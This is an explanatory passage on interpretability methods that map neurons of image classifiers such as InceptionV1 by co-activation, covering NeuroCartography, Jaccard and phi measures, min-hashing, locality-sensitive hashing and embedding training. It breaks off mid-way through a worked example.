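# Co-activation maps and interactive tools for inspecting neurons in neural networks

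## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to something?

A co-activation map is a two-dimensional picture of the neurons in a trained neural network, in which neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs lie close together. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, use these maps to explore a network. They pick a region, open a neuron and look at the images that activate it. Much of this work deals with image classifiers, networks that label what a photograph shows, and its vocabulary comes from there.

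An image classifier takes in an image's pixels as numbers, and each layer of the network computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs. A neuron "responds to dog snouts" if its activation tends to be high when the picture contains a dog snout and low when it doesn't. This response develops during training rather than being programmed by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the multipliers in the arithmetic) until the network labels most images correctly.

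Most of the tools in this area were developed around one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) as their entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, where it won the classification task. The weights in their table add up to about 6.8 million, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers have kept using the network partly because its neurons are easy to understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on ways of looking inside a classifier, gives this as the reason for choosing it and adds that nobody yet knew why its neurons were so easy to understand. Because the network was chosen for this quality, tools look better on it than they would on a typical network.

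The photographs matter as much as the network. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the challenge's training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes. The images came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked the labels. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to make the task harder. Dog breeds now make up 120 of the 1,000 classes, which helps explain why neurons throughout the network respond to dogs.

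### A Labrador in InceptionV1

The running example in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is a photograph of a Labrador retriever. InceptionV1 receives it as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A few ordinary layers shrink it to a grid of 28 by 28 positions. Nine larger modules follow, named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each module runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) in parallel with a fourth branch that takes local maxima, then stacks all the outputs. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) presents an interactive tool built around a map of neurons. Although the modules contain smaller layers, the paper follows earlier interpretability work in treating the nine modules as the network's main layers.

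By mixed4c, in the middle of the network, the photograph has become a block of numbers 14 positions high, 14 wide and 512 deep, which makes 100,352 activations. The 512 slices are the channels. Each channel is one detector, a fixed set of weights that the network applies at every position of the grid. If *p* is the block from the previous layer, the activation of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

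$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{i,j,c}w_k(i,j,c)\;p_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

The sum runs over a small window of neighbouring positions (*i*, *j*) and over every channel *c* of the previous block, and *b* is a constant. The weights *w* do not depend on *x* or *y*, so channel *k* does the same calculation over the dog's ear as over the grass next to it. The "max" turns every negative result into zero, so an activation of zero means no response. Activations have no upper limit.

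Park and colleagues use "neuron" and "channel" to mean the same thing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses "neuron" only for a single cell of the block, one channel at one position, so it counts tens of thousands of neurons where Park and colleagues would count hundreds. The channel is the more useful unit for a map of neurons because the same channel detects floppy ears wherever they appear in the picture.

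There are two obvious ways to cut the block. Taking one neuron at all positions gives its activation map, a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. For a floppy-ear neuron, the grid is near zero over the lawn and peaks where the Labrador's ears are. (An activation map shows one neuron's behaviour on one image. It is not a map of neurons, though the similar names are easily confused.) Taking all neurons at one position gives an activation vector, here a list of 512 numbers, which records everything the layer computes at that position. Over the ear, the high entries might belong to neurons for floppy ears and for fur. InceptionV1 has more than one floppy-ear neuron, and they appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to most strongly.

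People also speak of a neuron responding to a whole photograph. This requires reducing the 196 numbers in its activation map to one. Park and colleagues use the maximum, so a neuron responds strongly to an image if its map has a high peak anywhere, even if the peak comes from a single small ear in the corner.

The last of the nine layers, mixed5b, has 1,024 neurons, each with an activation at every position on a 7 by 7 grid. The network averages each neuron's activation over the 49 positions, and a final classification layer converts the 1,024 averages into a score for each of the 1,000 classes. If the network classifies the image correctly, "Labrador retriever" gets the highest score.

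### How much of the picture can affect a neuron

A neuron in an early layer cannot respond to a dog, for the simple reason that no dog fits into the part of the picture it covers. That part is its receptive field: the region of the input image that can affect the neuron's activation at a given position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a chain of *L* layers,

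$$r_0=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

where *k* is the width of a layer's filter and *s* is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Strides multiply, so a filter deep in the network covers far more pixels than a filter of the same size near the input. Where a network has parallel branches, as InceptionV1 does, the branch with the largest field sets the width.

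The filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list give 1 + 6·1 + 2·2 + 2·4 + 2·4 + 4·8 = 59 pixels for mixed3a. The same calculation for later layers gives the last column here.

| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
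| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The figures are for neurons in the 5×5 branch. A mixed3a neuron in the 1×1 branch covers 27 pixels, so coverage can differ by a factor of two within a layer.

From mixed4b onwards, the receptive field is wider than the photograph, and the surplus falls on blank padding around the edge. The position of an activation is still meaningful, because some pixels in a receptive field affect the activation much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence follows a bell curve and that the region with a real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A high activation over the Labrador's ear in mixed4c is therefore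 still mostly a response to the ear.

### What the word "responds" commits one to

A neuron that activates strongly on every dog photograph anyone tries may be responding to dogs, to fur, or to the lawns on which people photograph dogs. In *Zoom In*, an essay arguing that single neurons deserve close study, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that people often lack clear language for the difference between a detector for an object and a detector for a texture that happens to accompany it. They acknowledge that some researchers doubt that neurons have meanings of this kind at all.

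Olah and colleagues respond by gathering several kinds of evidence about particular neurons. Their most developed case is a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Images optimised to excite these neurons contain curves, and so do the real photographs that excite them most. When the researchers drew artificial curves, each neuron was active only near its own orientation, and it did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. The weights leading into a curve neuron can be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and setting weights by hand to follow that procedure reproduces much of the neuron's behaviour. The later neurons that use its output respond to circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues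 point out that this evidence does not rule out some rare second thing that also excites the neuron. The case is still strong, but it took a lot of work, and they concede that some of the tests become laborious for a neuron that responds to something as complicated as a dog's head. For most neurons, the label rests on much less evidence, often a quick look at a few images.

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so no single label describes them. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that all three share.

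A neuron that responds to dog heads from any angle doesn't count as polysemantic, since the angles are all views of one thing. Polysemantic neurons are a large part of why some researchers stopped inspecting individual neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of features to inspect instead.

### Thousands of neurons in no useful order

The nine main layers of InceptionV1 contain 5,488 neurons, and the narrower layers inside the modules add another 1,472. The neurons have numbers but no names, and a number reflects at most which branch of a module the neuron is in. Neurons with adjacent numbers, such as 55 and 56 in mixed4e, may have nothing in common.

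Going through all 5,488 neurons one by one, at ten minutes each, would take over 900 hours. Ten minutes is short compared with the time spent on the curve neurons. Olah and colleagues say they have spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

Inspecting neurons one by one takes time, but a bigger problem is that it hides what neurons do together. Park and colleagues show that neurons 460 and 483 of mixed4c both respond to dog faces. To notice this, someone inspecting neurons in order would have to remember the first on reaching the second, and there are some 15 million possible pairs. Worse, something the network clearly detects may not be represented by any single neuron. Mixed4c has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above and wheels below. According to Olah and colleagues, the network then spreads the car signal across several neurons in the next layer that mostly respond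 to dogs. Someone who inspected one of those neurons alone would see a dog neuron that unexpectedly also responds to cars, and couldn't tell that it was part of a group.

Researchers have three aids for inspecting neurons. Example patches are crops from real images that strongly activate a neuron. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate a neuron or a combination of neurons. A map lays out many items on a plane with related ones near each other, which helps researchers decide which to inspect.

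### Maps of images, of activation vectors and of neurons

In this literature, "map" refers to three different things. All three are made by taking long lists of numbers and reducing them to two dimensions with an algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together. The maps can look much alike, but a point stands for something different in each. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask where the Labrador photograph would end up.

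On a map of images, an image of a dog would be one point, presumably near other dogs. Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* is a well-known example. He ran 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a convolutional network, took the 4,096 activations of a late layer as each image's code, and used t-SNE to place images with similar codes near each other. The result gives a good idea of which images the network treats as similar, but viewers have to guess what those images have in common, and the map doesn't show any neurons.

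On a map of activation vectors, each point represents the activations of all the neurons in a layer, often hundreds, at one position in an image. The photograph could therefore supply many points, up to 196 from mixed4c alone, with the ear and the grass in different places on the map. The best-known example is the activation atlas. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took one random position from each of a million images, laid out the resulting vectors, and drew a synthetic image for each cell of the layout.

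On a map of neurons, each point is a neuron, and the photograph only helps to decide where the points go. If it is among the images that most excite both a dog-face neuron and a furry-body neuron, that is a reason to put the two close together. NeuroCartography draws such a map with neurons from all the layers at once. Park and colleagues argue for this kind of map on the ground that someone who finds an interesting region on a map of images or activation vectors still doesn't know which neurons are responsible for it.

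However, a catalogue of single neurons may miss the point if a network rarely uses a neuron on its own. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. English is made of letters, but a chart of all 26 teaches less about what English can express than a list of common words. A co-activation map partly addresses this problem by placing each neuron according to which other neurons activate with it. How well this works depends on how co-activation is measured.

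## How is it measured whether two neurons are active together?

Two neurons can be active on the same photograph without being active at the same spot in it. In a picture of a car on a road, a car neuron and a road neuron are both active, but over different parts of the picture. In the picture of the Labrador, two dog-face neurons are both active over the face. A measure that compares whole photographs counts both pairs as co-active, while one that compares positions counts only the dog-face pair. NeuroCartography uses one measure of each kind.

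### Top images and overlapping activation maps

For each neuron *i*, Park and colleagues sort the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by the highest value in the neuron's activation map and keep the first 200. Call this set *X<sub>i</sub>*. The similarity of two neurons is then the Jaccard similarity of their sets, the number of shared images divided by the number of images in either set:

$$\text{SimTopImgs}(i,j)=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

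Since every set has 200 members, two neurons with *m* images in common have a similarity of *m*/(400 − *m*). Neurons that share half of their top images score 1/3, and neurons that share 50 score 50/350, or 0.143. Even a low score can be far above chance. Two sets of 200 drawn at random from 1.2 million photographs would share 0.03 images on average, so ten shared images are about 300 times what chance would give. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on data mining, similarly notes that a Jaccard similarity of 20% between two customers' purchases may be unusual enough to reveal similar tastes.

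The other measure compares two neurons from the same layer on a single image **x**. It marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero, then divides the number of positions marked for both neurons by the number marked for at least one:

$$\text{SimActMap}(i,j)=\frac{\#\{\text{positions where } Z_i(\mathbf{x})>0 \text{ and } Z_j(\mathbf{x})>0\}}{\#\{\text{positions where } Z_i(\mathbf{x})>0 \text{ or } Z_j(\mathbf{x})>0\}}$$

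*Z* is the activation map. This is Jaccard similarity again, computed over positions instead of photographs. If one dog-face neuron is active at 20 of the 196 positions in mixed4c, another is active at 22, and they share 18, their similarity is 18/24, or 0.75. If a car neuron is active at 60 positions, a road neuron is active at 50, and they share eight along the tyres, their similarity is 8/102, or 0.08.

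Park and colleagues describe the marked positions as the highly activated parts of the map, but the threshold in their definition is zero, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as an activation of 50. This matters because a neuron can be faintly active over much of a picture.

NeuroCartography groups the neurons within a layer in two steps. It first forms rough groups from the top images, then splits each group by comparing activation maps. Park and colleagues give the example of neurons for cars and roads, which could land in the same rough group but which the activation maps should separate. The dog-face neurons 460 and 483 of mixed4c stay together through both steps.

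Park and colleagues found that the curve neurons fell into the same rough group, but comparing their activation maps separated them. Each neuron responds to one orientation, so on a photograph of a plate, one would be active along the top edge and another along the side. Keeping them together is useful for finding where the network detects curves, but not for finding redundant neurons, since a curve neuron for one orientation can't replace one for another.

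Overlap in position is also limited evidence that two neurons detect the same thing. A fur neuron and a dog-face neuron can both be active over a furry face. In mixed5b, each step of the grid spans 32 pixels of the photograph, so neighbouring objects easily fall into one cell. There is also no natural similarity score at which "related" becomes "the same". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which studies learned features in vision models, takes a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 as a sign that two features may be redundant, but notes that it is hard to tell highly similar features from truly redundant ones automatically.

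NeuroCartography's map of neurons uses only the images that activate each neuron most strongly. Neurons close together on the map respond to things that tend to appear in the same photographs, but not necessarily to the same thing.

### How to avoid comparing every pair

With *N* neurons there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Leskovec (2025) gives the example of a million documents, which make about 500 billion pairs and would take more than five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. Park and colleagues avoid comparing every pair by using two standard techniques. Min-hashing turns each set of top images into a list of numbers that can be used to estimate Jaccard similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then uses these lists to sort similar neurons into the same buckets.

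In an example with five photographs, *a* to *e*, neuron 1 has the top images {*a*, *d*} and neuron 2 has {*a*, *c*, *d*}. They share two of the three images in their combined sets, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/3. Min-hashing shuffles the photographs, say into the order *b*, *e*, *a*, *d*, *c*. A neuron's min-hash is the first photograph in this order that belongs to its set. For both neurons that is *a*, so their min-hashes match.

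In a random shuffle, the chance that two neurons' min-hashes match equals their Jaccard similarity. Photographs in neither set, here *b* and *e*, make no difference. Among *a*, *c* and *d*, each is equally likely to come first. If *a* or *d* comes first, it is the min-hash of both neurons. If *c* comes first, it is the min-hash of neuron 2 only, and neuron 1's min-hash is a later photograph. The chance of a match is therefore 2/3. In general, it is the number of shared images divided by the number of images in either set. Shuffling a million photographs thousands of times would be slow, so in practice a hash function gives each photograph a scrambled number, and the min-hash is the lowest number in the neuron's set.

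Locality-sensitive hashing repeats this with *n* different hash functions and splits the *n* min-hashes into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Within each band, neurons whose *r* numbers are all identical go into the same bucket. Park and colleagues group two neurons together if they share a bucket in at least one band, which avoids having to go through all the pairs.

The chance that a pair ends up together follows from its similarity *s*. The two neurons agree on one min-hash with probability *s*, and on all *r* numbers in a band with probability *s<sup>r</sup>*. They fail to match in a given band with probability 1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*, and in all *b* bands with probability (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)*<sup>b</sup>*. So

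$$P(\text{same bucket at least once})=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

Plotted against *s*, this is an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for dissimilar pairs, close to one for similar pairs, and steep in between. A larger *r* makes a match less likely and moves the steep part to the right, while a larger *b* gives each pair more chances to match and moves the steep part to the left.

For the top images, Park and colleagues use *r* = 3 and *b* = 2000, which gives these probabilities:

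| Top images shared (of 200) | Similarity *s* | Probability of being grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.081 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.143 | 0.997 |

The chance passes one half at about 26 shared images, so in effect "co-active" means sharing roughly an eighth of the top images. This threshold depends heavily on *r*. With the same 2,000 bands, it would be about 7 shared images for *r* = 2 and about 68 for *r* = 5. Park and colleagues tried values from 2 to 5 and chose 3 because the example patches in the resulting groups looked coherent. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it means the groups already reflect a human judgment about which patches look coherent before anyone uses them to judge the network.

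About 33 of every 1,000 pairs that share only ten images would also be grouped by chance. The method in *Finding Similar Items* deals with such false positives by checking the similarity of each pair that shares a bucket. Park and colleagues group the pairs without that check and rely on comparing activation maps to separate neurons that don't belong together.

For a network as small as InceptionV1, hashing the top images saves little. The settings require 6,000 min-hashes per neuron to represent a set of only 200 images. The nine main layers contain about 1.9 million pairs of neurons from the same layer, and comparing them all would take two seconds at Leskovec's rate. The slow part of building NeuroCartography was computing the activation maps for all the images, which Park and colleagues did twice, taking about five hours each time on a machine with eight graphics processors. Hashing becomes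 worthwhile as the number of neurons grows, because its running time rises in proportion to the number of neurons rather than the number of pairs.

### One matching image is enough

To compare activation maps, Park and colleagues sample up to 100 images from the top images of the neurons in a rough group and hash the marked positions for each image separately. The settings here, *r* = 15 and *b* = 20, are much stricter. On a single image, two neurons whose maps overlap with *s* = 0.9 match with probability 0.99. The probability drops to 0.09 at *s* = 0.7 and is below 0.001 at *s* = 0.5. It is one half at an overlap of about 0.8.

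However, two neurons need to match on only one of the sampled images to stay together. If they overlap by 0.7 on every one of 100 images, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-0.09)^{100}\approx 0.9999$$

assuming that the random draws for different images are independent. At an overlap of 0.6 on every image the chance is about 0.61, and at 0.5 it is about 0.06. The overlap at which two neurons are as likely as not to stay together is therefore about 0.59, well below the 0.8 that applies to one image. This may be why Park and colleagues saw little change when they varied the number of sampled images between 50 and 200. By the same arithmetic, that range moves the halfway point only from 0.62 to 0.56.

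In practice, overlap varies from image to image, and a single unusual image can determine whether two neurons are matched. Suppose two neurons are each active, however faintly, at 190 of the 196 positions in one image. They must share at least 184 positions, so their overlap is at least 0.94 whatever they respond to, and a match is almost certain, even if they never overlap in any other image. Setting the activation threshold above zero would help, as would requiring a match on several images.

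The damage is limited because both neurons must already be in the same rough group, and completely unrelated neurons rarely are. The likely mistake is to label two related neurons as detectors of the same thing, such as a car neuron and a road neuron that are both active over a whole street scene.

### Correlation, cosine similarity and phi

Other tools keep more of each neuron's activity than its top images. Write *A<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) for the highest activation of neuron *i* on image *x*. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) describes each neuron by its list of these values over every image in a test set. One can compare two such lists by their correlation,

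$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x\big(A_i(x)-\bar A_i\big)\big(A_j(x)-\bar A_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_x\big(A_i(x)-\bar A_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x\big(A_j(x)-\bar A_j\big)^2}}$$

where the bar marks a neuron's average over all images. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together in exact proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. NeuroX, a software toolkit whose clustering code works on neurons' activations over the tokens of a text, groups neurons by correlation and by default ignores the sign. That is useful for finding neurons that carry the same information, but it can put two neurons in one group because they are never active together.

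One can also average over classes first. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, take a neuron's average activation for each class and subtract its average over all classes. Call the result *c<sub>i</sub>*(*g*) for class *g*. The cosine similarity of two neurons is

$$\cos_{ij}=\frac{\sum_g c_i(g)\,c_j(g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g c_i(g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g c_j(g)^2}}$$

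For convolutional networks, Krug and colleagues keep a separate average for each position of the activation map, so the comparison also takes into account where a neuron is active. One of their methods links the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons in a layer, which is about 610 of the 8,128 possible pairs in a layer of 128 neurons. The drawback of a fixed percentage is that a layer full of near-duplicates gets as many links as a layer of the same size in which no two neurons have much in common.

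The phi coefficient uses only whether each neuron is on or off. Let *n*<sub>11</sub> be the number of images on which both neurons are on, *n*<sub>00</sub> the number on which both are off, *n*<sub>10</sub> the number on which only *i* is on, and *n*<sub>01</sub> the number on which only *j* is on. Then

$$\phi_{ij}=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

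This is what the correlation formula gives when every activation is either 0 or 1.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Neuron A responds to animal faces, and neuron B responds to animal legs, which don't appear in close-ups of faces. Neuron C is active on nearly everything.

| Image | Class | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, close-up | dog | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Dog, running | dog | 0 | 8 | 8 |
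| Cat, close-up | cat | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat, running | cat | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Car in a street | car | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Car in a studio | car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only six images, take the top two for each neuron instead of the top 200. The scores are then:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of the top two images | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation over all images | −0.49 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
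| Cosine similarity of class averages | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Phi | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A and C look identical when compared by their top images, although C responds to running animals and a street scene almost as strongly as to close-ups. A and B are never active on the same photograph, but their class averages are identical because both respond to dogs and cats in the same proportions. Their averages would be very different if the classes were "close-up" and "running" instead of species. C is equally close to A and B when measured by phi, because C is on for every image that activates either of them and phi does not measure its slight preference for close-ups. Correlation includes that preference, so it places C closer to A.

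None of these answers is wrong, because each measure defines "active together" differently. There is little evidence on which definition suits a map of neurons best. The most direct comparison uses learned features from a language model. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped the same features by five on/off measures, including Jaccard similarity and phi, and checked how well each grouping agreed with the directions that represent the features inside the model. The grouping by phi agreed best, although all five measures produced a large group of features for code and mathematics. Agreement with these directions is only one way to judge a measure, and the result might differ for neurons in an image classifier.

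Like Park and colleagues, Li and colleagues had to choose between broad and narrow co-activation. They counted two features as active together if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). A block of text corresponds to a whole photograph, and a single token to a position within it.

### Very active neurons

If two unrelated neurons are each active on a fraction *p* of all images, the Jaccard similarity between the sets of images that activate them is about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.33 for neurons active on half the images and 0.005 for neurons active on 1% of them. Very active neurons therefore look similar even if they are unrelated, and rarely active neurons look different from all others.

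The second effect can mislead researchers looking for new features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a learned feature as new if its Jaccard similarity to every feature in a reference set is below 0.1. The paper acknowledges that random sets of rare activity routinely fall below this threshold, so some features count as new only because they are rarely active. A sensible precaution, for neurons as well as features, is to compare the score with what unrelated units that are active equally rarely would get.

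Keeping exactly 200 top images per neuron removes this problem because every neuron's set is then the same size. Phi instead subtracts the overlap expected by chance, so unrelated neurons score around zero however active they are.

Phi can be low, though, when one neuron is active much more often than the other, even if the rarer one is never active alone. If a floppy-ear neuron is on for 1% of images and a dog neuron is on for 50%, including every image with floppy ears, their phi is only 0.10 and their Jaccard similarity is 0.02. The overlap coefficient, another measure that Li and colleagues tried, divides the number of shared images by the size of the smaller set. It is 1 for this pair, but it is also 1 for a rare neuron paired with any neuron that is always on. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) corrects for very active features by dividing the number of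 times two features occur together by how often they are active. The paper uses this to study families in which a general feature accompanies several specific ones that rarely accompany each other, as "dog" might accompany "Beagle" and "Maltese".

### Strongest responses and the choice of photographs

Two hundred images are less than 0.02% of ImageNet. They may be a fair sample of what activates a neuron that responds to one thing, but may not be for a polysemantic neuron. If cat faces excite neuron 55 of mixed4e slightly more than car fronts do, its top 200 images could contain only cats, and its similarity to car neurons would be zero. If its top images are evenly mixed, it could share 100 with a cat neuron and 100 with a car neuron, and the hashing would group it with both. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) suggests that highly activating inputs alone describe sparse autoencoder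 units better than they describe ordinary neurons, because those units are more likely to respond to one thing.

Measures that use all images avoid this blind spot but include weak activations, which far outnumber strong ones. A dog neuron may respond faintly to a lawn, and it isn't clear that this response should count when comparing it with other neurons. Park and colleagues kept each neuron's set of images small. Larger sets would reveal more similar pairs, but with a million images per neuron, nearly all the sets would be the same. They chose 200 images as the highest number that gave good groups in a reasonable running time.

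How much a neuron's top 200 images cover depends on the dataset. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so a single dog breed could fill a neuron's whole set. If one dog-face neuron responds slightly more to Beagles and another slightly more to Maltese, they could have no top images in common, even though both are active on every dog. In a dataset with only 200 dogs, the same two neurons would have nearly identical sets. Similarly, a car neuron and a road neuron would score much lower on photographs of cars in showrooms.

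A similarity score should appear with the dataset used to compute it. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features, lists correlated neurons on its page for one feature of a small language model and gives the data behind the page as 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each.

The choice of dataset can even create a group. Park and colleagues found that neurons 86, 113, 289 and 337 of mixed5b, which were all in one cluster, respond to watermarks. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, where watermarks are common. In a dataset without watermarks, the top images for these four neurons would show whatever else weakly activates them, and there would be no particular reason for the four sets of images to overlap.

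## How are these measurements turned into a two-dimensional map?

A similarity measure gives one number for each pair of neurons, whereas a map needs two coordinates for each neuron. No layout can reproduce all the similarities exactly. For example, if four neurons share no top images with one another, all six pairs are as dissimilar as possible, so a faithful map would place the four neurons at equal distances from each other. But at most three points in a plane can be equally far from each other. A layer has hundreds of neurons, so every map distorts something, and layout methods differ mainly in what they distort.

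### The first maps and clusters of neurons

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues drew what they believed to be the first maps of artificial neurons. They ran 2,000 test images through a small network and defined the dissimilarity of two neurons as 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation of their activations. They then used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places the neurons as points so that all the distances between them match the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible.

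The map of the last hidden layer of a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed no clear pattern until Rauber and colleagues coloured each neuron by how well it separated 8s from the other digits. The neurons that did this well were close together. Before training, the corresponding neurons were scattered across the map. Rauber and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of house numbers and coloured each neuron by the digit it picked out best. The colours formed compact groups even though the layout had used no labels, which is good evidence that a neuron's position on a map can reflect what it does.

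*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi et al., 2016) presented CNNVis, a tool that sorts the neurons of a layer into clusters. The tool describes each neuron by its average activation for each class and uses standard clustering algorithms to group neurons with similar averages. Each cluster appears as a rectangle packed with image patches, with larger patches for more important neurons. Liu and colleagues expected the algorithm to make mistakes, so they let users drag neurons between clusters. One expert moved a neuron that responded to patches of colour from a cluster of neurons for stripes to one where most neurons responded to colour.

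Grouping neurons into clusters leaves no distances for readers to misread, but it forces every neuron into one cluster, however poorly it fits. For this reason, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for making such maps, suggests that clustering may distort data even more than a two-dimensional layout does.

### From top images to pairs of neurons

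NeuroCartography first gives every neuron an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for related neurons, and then reduces the embeddings to two dimensions to draw the map. Park and colleagues argue that a longer list captures abstract relationships better than two coordinates could.

To find related neurons, the method goes through the images one at a time. For each image, it lists all the neurons, from any layer, that have that image among their top 200. It then shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next one. Suppose a photograph of a Maltese is a top image for six neurons, and the shuffled order is 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2. The pairs are then (4, 1), (1, 6), (6, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 2). A list of *L* neurons gives *L* − 1 pairs instead of all *L*(*L* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a hundred neurons give 99 pairs instead of 4,950.

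InceptionV1 has 6,960 neurons, counting those inside the modules. Each neuron has 200 top images, so one pass over all the images gives fewer than 1.4 million pairs, compared with about 24 million possible pairs of neurons. Each additional neuron adds at most 200 pairs, so the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

The shuffling also affects how much each image counts. Two neurons on a list of length *L* end up next to each other with probability 2/*L*, so for any particular pair, an image with 100 neurons on its list counts a tenth as much as an image with ten. That seems reasonable, because an image that excites many neurons is weak evidence that any two of them are related.

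The drawback is that the pairing is partly random. If two neurons share ten top images, each of which is also a top image for 18 other neurons, they should be paired once on average, but there is a 35% chance that one pass never pairs them. With 50 shared images, this chance drops to about 0.5%.

Park and colleagues argue that missing pairs do little harm because other pairs make up for them. If neuron *a* is paired with *b*, and *b* with *c*, then *a* and *c* are probably related too. This holds when the overlaps are large. If *a* and *b* share 190 of their 200 top images, and so do *b* and *c*, then *a* and *c* must share at least 180. But if each pair shares only 100, *a* and *c* may share none. Polysemantic neurons are the obvious problem for this argument. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats and car fronts, could pull the cat neurons and the car neurons towards each other on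 the map, even if no photograph excites both groups.

### How the embedding is trained

Let *V<sub>i</sub>* be the embedding of neuron *i*, *s<sub>ij</sub>* the dot product of *V<sub>i</sub>* and *V<sub>j</sub>* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and *D* the set of pairs. Training looks for the embeddings that minimise

$$J=\sum_{(i,j)\in D}\Big(-\log\sigma(s_{ij})+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[-\log\sigma(-s_{im})-\log\sigma(-s_{jm})\big]\Big)$$

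Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *m* runs over *M* = 10 random neurons from the same layer. The first term is small when the paired neurons' embeddings point in the same direction. The terms in square brackets are small when both embeddings point away from those of the random neurons.

Park and colleagues introduce the random neurons to speed up training, but the random neurons' more basic use is to keep the map from collapsing into a single dot. Without them, giving every neuron the same long vector would bring *J* close to zero.

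Training lowers *J* by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each embedding a little in the direction that reduces *J* fastest. For neuron *i*, one update is

$$V_i\leftarrow V_i+\gamma\Big[\sigma(-s_{ij})\,V_j-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(s_{im})\,V_m\Big]$$

and the update for *j* has the same form. The learning rate *γ* is 0.01. Each update adds a little of the partner's vector and subtracts a little of each random neuron's vector.

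Here is one update with two-dimensional vectors and a single random neuron. Let the dog-face neuron be *V<sub>i</sub>* = (1, 0), the furry-body neuron *V<sub>j</sub>* = (0, 1), and the random neuron, which responds to cars, *V<sub>m</sub>* = (1, −1). The dot products are 0 for dog face and furry body, 1 for dog face and car, and −1 for furry body and car. Putting these through *σ* gives 0.5, 0.731 and 0.269. So

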